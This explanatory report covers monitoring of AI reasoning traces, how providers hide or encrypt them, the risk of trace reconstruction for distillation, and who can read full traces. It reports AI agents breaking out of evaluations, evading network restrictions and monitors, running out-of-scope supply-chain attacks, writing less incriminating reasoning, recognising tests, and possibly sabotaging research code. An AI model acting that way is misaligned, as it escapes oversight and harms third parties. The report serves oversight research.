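# Monitoring AI models when their reasoning text is hidden, absent or not stored

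## What a reasoning trace is and how monitors use it

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since 2024, AI companies have trained many of these models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call such systems reasoning models and the intermediate text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model uses the trace like scratch paper. The people responsible for the model can also read the trace, which sometimes contains plain evidence of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task or a decision to follow instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page.

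Supervisors can't always read a model's reasoning trace. Companies often hide the text from their customers, some of it is never stored, and models take some actions without writing any reasoning first. What a supervisor loses in these cases depends on what the trace would have contributed, which depends on how a model comes to write one.

### How a model reasons, acts and answers

Suppose that a company asks a model to repair a fault in its billing software. The model first generates reasoning tokens, which are notes on where the fault might lie and which file to open. It then generates a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises as a command. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model continues to reason and make calls until it generates an answer for the user. Engineers call a model that works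 in this loop an agent. The model generates the reasoning, the calls and the answer in the same way, token by token, and markers in the text separate them, so the software can send the answer to one place and the reasoning to another.

Training affects a model's reasoning differently from its answers. A reasoning model learns by reinforcement learning: it attempts many problems, and the training program rewards the attempts that end well. Because the reward depends on the outcome, training shapes the trace only through its contribution to that outcome, and nobody grades the text itself for tone or decency. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad statement of the case for reading traces. It is a position paper by roughly forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK government and several universities and research groups.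 Korbak and colleagues infer from this training method that a trace may contain things that training suppresses in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The older practice of asking an ordinary chat model to think out loud lacks this advantage, because the reasoning is part of the output and comes under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless.

A tool call shows what an agent did but seldom why. Korbak and colleagues collect examples of reasoning from earlier experiments, including the line "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A payment log would record an amount and an account number, just as it would for a payment the user had ordered, but the reasoning reveals that an attacker caused the transfer. Other traces contain blunt phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". The reasoning also comes before the action, so a supervisor who reads it in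 time can stop the action. Traces can also be useful when no bad action follows. Researchers have found models writing that they would pretend to have agreeable goals, and developers have learned from traces that a model had recognised it was being tested, or that a poor score came from a bug in the testing software.

### Monitors and their errors

A monitor is a person or program that examines evidence about a run and flags suspect behaviour. Traces are long and agents are numerous, so the monitor is now commonly a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the monitor flags a step, the surrounding software can block it, have the agent try again, or pass the case to a human reviewer. According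 to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors during training, testing and ordinary use.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does. The miss rate is the share of bad runs that it fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags anyway. Neither number alone indicates how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how rare bad runs are. Take 10,000 runs of which 10 are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and raises false alarms on 1% of the good ones. It flags 9 of the 10 bad runs. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990, which makes about 100. A reviewer then has some 109 alerts, of which 9 are real, or about 8%. In general, if *b* is the share of bad runs, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

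*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When bad runs are this rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching every bad run would raise that share only to about 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half.

Whether a hundred false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one triggers. Having a security analyst spend an hour on every alert would be expensive. If an alert only makes the software discard the step and draw a new one from the model, a false alarm does little harm, and Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can then be useful. They also caution that a miss rate measured on agents that make no effort to hide may be misleadingly low, since much of the danger may come from agents, or human attackers, that try to evade the monitor.

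### Monitorability and faithfulness

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other available evidence. Monitorability therefore depends on what evidence the monitor has. An employee of the provider (the company that runs the model) who has the full trace may find an agent easy to monitor, while a customer who has only the answer may find the same agent hard to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) repeats a definition used by OpenAI's researchers, which adds that one monitors for something in particular, such as whether an action will cause harm, so a trace may be very good evidence on one question and worthless on another.

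A trace's faithfulness, meaning whether it gives the real causes of the answer, is easily confused with its usefulness to a monitor. Suppose the billing agent cannot make a test pass and writes that it will delete the test to hide the fault. The trace may leave out half of what happened inside the network, which would make it partly unfaithful, but any monitor could still use it to catch the deletion. Conversely, Korbak and colleagues consider a model that uses ordinary words with private meanings that no reader can decode. Such text could be what drives the answer and still be useless to a monitor.

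One kind of faithfulness test alters the trace and checks whether the answer changes. If it does not, the trace may not have contributed to the answer. Researchers have used such results as a stand-in for monitorability. Korbak and colleagues object that the tests mostly involve simple question answering and do not separate cases in which the model had to write its reasoning down from cases in which it merely happened to. A model can answer an easy question without any written steps, so a misleading trace there is weak evidence about what a trace would contain during a long and difficult sabotage. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead measures two properties of the trace that a language model can score with little computation. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains the steps a person would need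 to reach the same answer. High scores on both do not rule out that the model also reasoned about something else.

### When a model has to write things down

The case for relying on traces is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without them, because long serial reasoning has to pass through the text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result that the model computes in an upper layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and then takes that token as input. So a model with 100 layers has at most 100 layers' worth of consecutive steps for an answer that it gives at once, however long the question. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of steps can run to about 100,000.

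Korbak and colleagues build on this to describe what they call the externalized reasoning property, which has two parts. The first is that transformers must use the trace as working memory for hard enough tasks, which follows from their architecture. The second is that humans can by default understand the trace. This is an observation about current models, which learned from human writing to use words roughly as humans do. More training that rewards only outcomes could gradually move models away from this usage, and so could rewarding the trace for how it looks. A new architecture could remove the first part if it allowed latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in the network's internal numbers.

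A model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it does not need to, and many of the blunt confessions in the literature may come from this tendency alone. A confession is useful evidence whether or not the model needed to write it, but the distinction matters when the trace looks innocent. If the model could have planned the misdeed without writing, an innocent trace proves little. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring under those conditions can detect some misbehaviour but does not by itself give strong evidence of safety. An innocent trace is much stronger evidence if the misdeed required long written planning. It is still not proof, because the steps the model had to write might look harmless and it might leave the incriminating part unwritten.

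The argument therefore depends on whether the worst harms need that much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control. They call the general question open, and they expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more without it. The range of such tasks has since shrunk. In AISI tests that the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. Contest problems are much shorter than a covert operation lasting days, so the necessity argument still holds for the hardest tasks, but an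 innocent trace from Astra is weaker evidence of harmless behaviour than one from its predecessors. Pachocki and colleagues find that models which predict text better also reason better without writing, though they call their measures imperfect proxies. They expect monitoring through the trace to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure the monitorability of their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, endorsed much the same approach in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). When Astra appeared in September 2026, safety researchers said that it did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written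 the 2025 paper.

### Where oversight can look

A trace is one source of evidence among several. In May 2026 AISI published a survey of the whole field, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities and added a literature review and their own analysis. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the post that presents the survey, names four places where a supervisor can look:

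- the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, from which small classifiers called probes can read off certain properties
- the reasoning text
- the agent's external actions, such as the commands it runs and the payments it makes
- the messages that agents send to one another.

A missing trace deprives the supervisor only of the reasoning text, but AISI considers this the best source of evidence. In his summary of the survey, Taylor ranks reasoning text as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works where a harmful action is plainly incriminating. He considers methods that examine activations a promising backstop. Simple probes have begun to enter commercial use, while the more ambitious techniques remain experimental.

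According to the survey, present methods largely work on present systems, but their foundations are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and no replacement is mature enough yet. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count more than twenty ways this erosion could happen. These are expert judgements, not measurements. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will displace written reasoning, and about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards that block or undo suspicious steps, will be enough to prevent harm. Both questions bear directly on cases where the trace is missing. Measurements followed in December, when the AISI team reported from its tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the team had expected in May, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

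### Four ways a trace can be unavailable

"Hidden reasoning" can refer to several situations that call for different remedies. In the mildest, the model writes a full trace and the provider's own monitors may read it, but the provider withholds it from customers and outside evaluators. Withholding is common enough that a study that needs full traces has to choose its models accordingly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the company's own models with three from other developers that give such access: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. More access would solve the problem, but Korbak and colleagues worry that if users could see every trace, companies would come under pressure to train the text to look safe, which might make it unreliable as evidence, so they make no recommendation either way.

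A provider may instead replace the trace with a summary, usually written by a second model. The summary may be accurate, but a reader without the original cannot check, and a monitor that works from the summary will miss anything left out of it.

A monitor may read the full trace while the agent is working and find nothing wrong, but the provider may later delete the text. If the billing company discovers a month later that customer records have leaked, and the trace is already gone, an investigator has to reconstruct the agent's reasons from its actions. Taylor therefore recommends in the survey that developers keep logs sufficient to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

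Finally, the model may never have written the reasoning. Access rights and storage policies cannot help in that case, and a supervisor has to turn to actions or activations. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that some successful simulated attacks in the company's tests of Astra consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning tokens, even at the highest reasoning settings. A customer who never receives traces cannot distinguish such a run from one in which the model planned the attack at length and the provider withheld the text.

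## How and why companies withhold reasoning text

Most businesses use commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider over the internet. A supervisor on the customer's side can therefore read only what the provider includes in its replies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send either a summary of the reasoning trace or no readable reasoning. They often add an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the customer's software can store and send back but not read.

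### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent repairing the fault in the company's billing software runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. The company's agent software sends Anthropic a request containing the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model generates its full trace on Anthropic's servers, perhaps including a statement that the fault is probably in the file that calculates tax, and then generates a call to open that file.

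Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes a request setting that determines what happens to the trace next. Under "summarized", a second model condenses the trace and the customer receives the summary, which is never given to the model that did the reasoning. Under "omitted", the customer receives an empty text field. Either way, the reply also includes the encrypted reasoning block, a field called a signature that holds the full trace in encrypted form. Omitting the text saves time but not money, because Anthropic charges for every token of the full trace under both settings.

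The company's software opens the tax file and sends the contents in a second request. A model retains nothing from earlier requests, so the new one must include everything the model should take into account, including the reasoning that led it to open the file. The software therefore returns the encrypted block unchanged. Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original trace back into the model's input, and the model continues. The same exchange follows every tool call. By the end of a long repair, the company may hold the agent's reasoning for the whole job in dozens of blocks that it cannot read.

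OpenAI and Google use the same arrangement under other names. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that models perform better and cost less when they have access to their earlier reasoning. Google calls its blocks thought signatures. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models check for them more strictly than earlier versions did, and a request without the required signatures produces an error even at the lowest reasoning setting.

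### Why the customer carries a text it cannot read

A provider could instead keep each trace on its own servers and look it up when the next request arrives. OpenAI and Google both offer this. The customer's software sends the ID of the previous response, and the server restores the reasoning, so no block has to pass between them. But a customer such as a hospital or a bank may insist on zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store the customer's inputs and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. Storing traces would undermine such a contract, because they routinely repeat what the customer sent.

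The encrypted block solves this problem because the customer stores the encrypted trace while the provider keeps the key. The provider's server needs the readable trace only while it handles a request, and can discard it afterwards. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that it sends encrypted blocks by default whenever the customer has switched storage off or has a zero data retention contract.

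The design removes the technical need to store traces between requests, but a provider can still keep copies for other purposes, such as investigating abuse, depending on its policy. If it keeps none, only the customer has a copy of the trace, and the customer cannot read it.

Anthropic also uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block. Without this check, a customer could write false reasoning, send it back and have the model continue as if the reasoning were its own. On its recent models, Anthropic also checks the earlier conversation, and the API may reject the request if the customer has changed the instructions or an earlier message. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops the reasoning if the customer has edited what came before it.

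OpenAI also drops earlier reasoning when a customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. It describes these removals as one of its safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Researchers reported in August 2026 that outsiders could read encrypted reasoning blocks.

### Disclosure since o1

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024 when it hid the full reasoning trace of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, from users. Two prominent models released in early 2025 departed from this pattern. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, publishing its parameters, which let anyone with suitable computers run it and read its full trace. Anthropic then chose to show the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

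Anthropic reversed this policy in stages. With Claude 4, in May 2025, it began to return summaries, although it said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need condensing and that customers would see the rest in full. Amazon resells Claude through its cloud service, AWS. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking output, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full trace. Anthropic now says that customers never see the raw trace. By April 2026 it had also changed the default for new models. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that customers of Claude Mythos Preview received no reasoning text unless they asked for a summary.

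For a time, Anthropic offered some customers a way to get the full reasoning text. In its June 2025 guide *Extended thinking*, Anthropic told customers who needed the full output of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team, and it repeated the offer in October. In January 2026, Amazon told its own customers in AWS's *Extended thinking* to contact their account team for the same purpose. Neither company published the terms of access, so it is unclear who obtained it.

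Google was offering summaries by May 2025, when its documentation for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash described them. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, from June 2026, customers receive only the final output unless they ask for a summary, and the API returns at most a summary even though they pay for the full trace.

This table compares what customers receive when a model's reasoning is switched on. The entries are based on each company's documentation as of November 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic, and June 2026 for Google.

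| Developer | Returned by default | Available on request | Access to the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No readable reasoning; an encrypted block if OpenAI is not storing the response | A summary; for the latest models, OpenAI may first require the customer's organisation to verify itself | None through the API |
| Anthropic | An encrypted block, with an empty text field on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models and a summary on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | A summary, or short progress updates only | No display setting returns it; in 2025 customers could ask the sales team |
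| Google | The final output and an encrypted block | A summary | None through the API |
| DeepSeek (R1) | The full trace | Nothing further is needed | Anyone who runs the model |

The progress updates in Anthropic's row are a recent addition. Between tool calls, some Claude models write a note on what they have just found and what they will do next. They write it for the person watching the agent, so it resembles an answer more than scratch work. Customers receive only a summary of the note, and under "summarized" they cannot tell it from a summary of reasoning. A monitor could therefore treat text the model wrote for a reader as text it wrote to solve the problem.

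OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens the model generated, even to customers who receive none of the text. Anthropic does too, as the current version of its *Extended thinking* explains. A customer who records these counts can at least distinguish runs with no reasoning from runs with thousands of reasoning tokens. The presence of an encrypted block is a less reliable sign of how much the model reasoned, because Google includes one even when the model has barely reasoned.

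### What developers lose

Developers want to read the reasoning so that they can understand failures and improve their prompts, and Google recommends studying its summaries for this purpose. Anthropic's older Claude 4 models return more detailed opening lines, which the company describes as particularly helpful for the same kind of work. Claude Mythos Preview omits these lines because it condenses the trace from the first token.

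Summaries can also disappear. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had stopped returning summaries for requests that had previously produced them. Summaries still arrived when the developer streamed the output, receiving it piece by piece as the model generated it. Google warns in its documentation that software must handle empty summaries, which can occur, for example, when a simple request involves too little reasoning to summarise. This would not explain why the same requests had worked earlier, and the post gives no cause.

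In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that OpenAI would not supply an encrypted copy of reasoning it was already storing. The developer's processing mode required storage, so they could not move a conversation to another project, or resume it after 30 days, with its reasoning intact. OpenAI's documented answer is to refer to the stored response by its identifier, which works only while OpenAI keeps the response and the customer stays within the same account.

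These are only two reports, so they do not show how common such problems are. The loss of portability, however, follows from the design. Only the provider can decrypt a block, so a customer who moves to a competitor loses the agent's reasoning. Switching between one provider's models can also lose it. On Anthropic's API, a conversation keeps its earlier reasoning when it moves up from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1, but loses it when it moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5.

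Customers also cannot get around the restriction by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. On several recent Claude models, such a request may lead to a refusal, which Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction". Even when a model complies, it writes a new text for the user, and the customer cannot compare that text with the reasoning trace.

### Preventing imitation

Companies have given several reasons for withholding reasoning text despite these drawbacks. When OpenAI launched o1, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to keep the reasoning text useful for monitoring. Anthropic has said less. Its guide for customers moving to Claude 4 said that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", as the software developer Simon Willison noted (Willison, in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*). Anthropic's documentation still uses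 the phrase but doesn't define misuse.

The most concrete danger is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's reasoning traces. The traces provide worked examples of every step, which teach far more than the answers do. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competing laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large campaigns to collect its models' output for training. Anthropic had by then been returning summaries instead of full traces for nine months, so it evidently did not consider hiding the traces sufficient protection.

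Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much protection hiding the trace gives. They took the part of an imitator who can reach GPT-5 mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, only through its API. The imitator first needs a program that can write a plausible trace. To build one, the researchers took 10,000 problems, had an open-weight model solve them with its reasoning visible, and had another model condense each trace into a summary. They then trained an "inversion model" to work backwards. Given a problem *x*, an answer *y* and a summary *b*, it learned to generate the trace *t* that had led to them. The training minimised the average of

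−log *p*(*t* | *x*, *y*, *b*),

a quantity that falls as the inversion model assigns a higher probability to the real trace.

The researchers next sent 10,000 different problems to GPT-5 mini and collected its answers and summaries, which cost about $70. The inversion model wrote a trace for each problem. They then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on these reconstructed traces and tested it on MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They tried two sources of training data for the inversion model, DeepSeek's R1 and the far smaller and weaker R1-Distill. The scores below are percentages.

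| What Qwen was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Reconstructed traces, using R1 | 77.6 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| R1's own traces | 79.8 | 44.8 | 33.2 |
| Reconstructed traces, using R1-Distill | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| R1-Distill's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |

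Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen, the model trained to imitate GPT-5 mini, scored 56.8% on MATH500 after training on answers and summaries and 77.6% after training on reconstructed traces. Reconstruction therefore made GPT-5 mini's visible output much more useful as training material. But Qwen had scored 71.2% before any of this training, so the reconstructed traces raised its score by only 6.4 points, and they did not improve its programming score. Training on answers and summaries had lowered its MATH500 score, possibly because the short targets disrupted a model that its developer had already tuned for such problems.

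It is also doubtful that the gain came from GPT-5 mini. Training on R1's own traces, which are public, gave better results on all three tests, so an imitator with access to R1 had no need to query GPT-5 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are about equally good at mathematics. The version with R1-Distill isolates GPT-5 mini's contribution better. In that version, training on reconstructed traces beat training on the weak model's own traces by 10 points on MATH500, which must reflect information in GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. But Qwen finished only 2 points above its starting score, and its programming score fell.

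Another experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring what hiding a trace achieves. The researchers treated R1 as the model under attack, pretended that its traces were hidden, and used R1-Distill to reconstruct them. They could then compare training on the reconstructed traces with training on the real ones. On MATH500, the real traces raised Qwen's score by 8.6 points and the reconstructed ones by 0.6. On JEEBench, the gains were 16.5 and 8.0 points. When the researchers withheld the summaries as well, Qwen gained 1.4 points on JEEBench and fell below its starting score on MATH500. In these tests, hiding the traces removed at least half of the imitator's gain, and hiding the summaries too removed more.

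Hiding traces therefore slows imitation without preventing it, and the delay may depend on the imitator's resources. When the researchers raised the number of queries to GPT-5 mini from 5,000 to 15,000, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% to 80.8%. They expect reconstruction to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any open model, which is the case that most concerns a leading developer, but they did not test this case with a commercial model. The student models were also small (7 and 8 billion parameters), and the larger one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse at programming under every form of training.

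A reconstructed trace is of very little use for oversight. The inversion model produces reasoning that could have led to the answer. When the researchers compared its output with R1's real traces, the overlap in wording scored between 53 and 58 out of 100, and no outsider can make this comparison for a closed model like GPT-5 mini. Plausible reasoning is good enough for training an imitator, but a monitor needs the reasoning the model actually wrote. If the billing agent had planned to delete a failing test and then described the repair as complete, a reconstruction from its answer would most likely describe an honest repair.

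### Readability and unvetted text

User experience is a good reason to offer summaries. According to OpenAI, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a problem, and few users would read the length of a short book to check one answer. Omitting the text lets the answer appear sooner, which Anthropic gives as the main benefit of its "omitted" setting. These reasons justify summarizing or omitting the text by default, but they do not explain why a customer who wants the full text, and is already paying for it, has no setting that returns it.

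Another reason to withhold traces is that they can reveal confidential instructions, hidden safety policies or private information, as earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found. If the billing agent has read account records, its trace may repeat names and account numbers. A deployer that showed traces to its users could then expose one customer's details to another.

This argument is strong when the reasoning text reaches the public, but weaker when it reaches only the deployer, the organisation that builds on the model. The deployer supplied the account records and wrote most of the instructions, so it would learn little from the trace that it was not entitled to know. The provider's own safety policies are an exception, but a provider can protect them without hiding the whole trace. For example, Anthropic returned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full except for passages flagged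 by its safety systems, which it replaced with encrypted blocks.

### Keeping the trace free of pressure

The remaining reason bears most directly on monitoring. Korbak and colleagues worried that publishing every trace would push companies to train the text to look safe, though they did not report observing this. Publishing a summary instead relieves the pressure, because the company can make the summary presentable and leave the trace alone.

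Withholding the trace removes one reason for the provider to train on it, but the argument holds only if the provider does not train on it for other reasons. Hiding the text makes that harder to check. Outsiders who could read traces over several model versions might notice the language becoming blander or less informative. When the text is hidden, they must rely on the provider's account of its own training.

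Like the other reasons, this one is an argument against publishing reasoning text to everyone. An outside evaluator who reads the text under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to train on it or publish it, poses little risk of distillation and creates little pressure to make the text attractive.

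## Who can still read the full trace

Except with open-weight models, the provider decides who else may read a full trace. Outside evaluators and incident investigators can obtain the text by agreement, while most customers get a summary or nothing. A provider can read a trace while the agent is still working for a customer. Evaluators mostly read traces from their own tests, and investigators start after something has gone wrong.

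How much this matters depends on what the reader is looking for. UK AISI wants monitoring to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A command log would show that the billing agent had deleted a failing test, but it might not show whether the agent did so by mistake or to hide the fault.

### What providers say they monitor

The provider has the fullest view, because it can read each trace as the model generates it and can also examine the model's activations. Outsiders can examine activations only if the model is open-weight, as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, points out.

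OpenAI expanded its own monitoring after its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, a monitor covers every internal run in which an Astra model uses tools. It reviews the whole run, including the reasoning trace, and pages staff who can stop the work. OpenAI paused internal workloads that did not meet these requirements until they did.

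OpenAI added a similar system to its public service. The company says it monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, and that this takes significant computing power. The card describes this system as parallel to the internal one, which suggests that it also reads the reasoning, although the card's overview does not state this explicitly. The system would cover the billing agent, because it runs commands, but not a plain conversation, so OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards if a model without tools misleads a user.

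Some of the most worrying misbehaviour would happen where only the provider can see it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi reports that OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, considers how a model that helps with AI research might corrupt that research. The model could alter evaluation code, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that such contributions may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. A record of the model's actions would then contain little to arouse suspicion, and customers and outside evaluators would not normally see the work at all. OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring again and strengthened the containment of its internal training and evaluation.

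Monitoring also informs OpenAI's decisions about whether to continue training. In September 2026, OpenAI published a statement on safety cases for training, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that training is safe enough to go ahead. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar" of these cases and say that OpenAI has so far relied partly on reasoning traces for monitorability. To assess such a case, an outsider would therefore need to know what the traces contained and how well the monitors read them.

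All of this is OpenAI's account of its own systems, and the traces and alerts that would confirm it stay with the company. Parts of the account are more credible because they are unflattering. The Astra card says that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its trace, and that it can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

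These concessions complicate one of the card's more encouraging results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, but the count would also fall if Astra misbehaved just as often and wrote less about it. OpenAI may well be right, because it also has evidence of improvement from tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries.

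Someone also has to act quickly on a monitor's alerts. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The human response took much longer than the detection, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Mint does not report whether the agent's reasoning or its network traffic set off the alert.

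Anthropic is in the same technical position with Claude. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet. The Anadolu news agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April. Anthropic could in principle have read the reasoning from the start, but the public did not hear of the breaches until about three months later.

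### What outside evaluators see

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with government testers as voluntary. Early access to a product need not include its reasoning traces, and some tests do not require them. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through planted instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent. CAISI could demonstrate the danger by carrying out the attack, so it did not need the model's reasoning trace.

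The reasoning matters more when the evaluator is studying the model's conduct. Before Astra's release, AISI tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the task, planting malicious code in software that others depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

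A log of that exchange would look like a misunderstanding, because the agent asked, received a vague answer and went ahead. But Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes proceeded even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for those runs, because the model had recognised that perhaps nobody had considered its request. AISI could discover this only by reading the reasoning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also examined both the agents' reasoning and their behaviour in its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

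An evaluator's traces come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra results. In November 2026 OpenAI examined how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation, as summarised in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In one test the models expressed the suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In a sample of real Codex use the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down, but they suggest that an evaluator who reads only test traces may see an unusually cautious, or at least unusually watchful, version of the model. A provider can partly overcome this limitation if it has traces from real use, as OpenAI did for this comparison.

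### The restriction on AISI

Access can also come with conditions on how the evaluator processes the text. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

The request mattered because evaluators rely on language models to do most of the reading when they search traces for misconduct. A rule about which models may process the text therefore limits, in practice, which monitors evaluators may use.

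The loss of effectiveness is easiest to understand if models from one developer make similar errors. AISI warns of correlated failures, in which a monitor may share blind spots with an agent from the same family and accept the reasoning that misled the agent. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed runs by GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of violations when given only the actions, but 51% when also given the full trace. This result is consistent with a shared blind spot but does not prove one, because OpenAI's system card does not explain the decline and Exame reports no comparison with another developer's monitor on the same runs.

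Using different monitors for different developers also makes the results harder to compare. Suppose AISI wants to know whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents break rules more often. If it uses an OpenAI monitor for OpenAI's traces and another monitor for Anthropic's, a difference in the number of flags may come from the monitors rather than the agents. Using OpenAI's model for every developer's traces would remove that problem, but other developers might object to sending their reasoning text to a competitor.

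OpenAI may have had the same objection. Exame gives no reason for the request, but an evaluator who used a rival's commercial model to read OpenAI's traces would normally send the traces to the rival's servers. The same system card announces stronger protections against unauthorised distillation, in a passage Zvi quotes. If OpenAI made the request because it feared imitation, AISI could have addressed that by running another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, but a rule that allows only OpenAI's models excludes this too. And if AISI has to use the permitted models through OpenAI's service, OpenAI could see what its evaluator is searching for.

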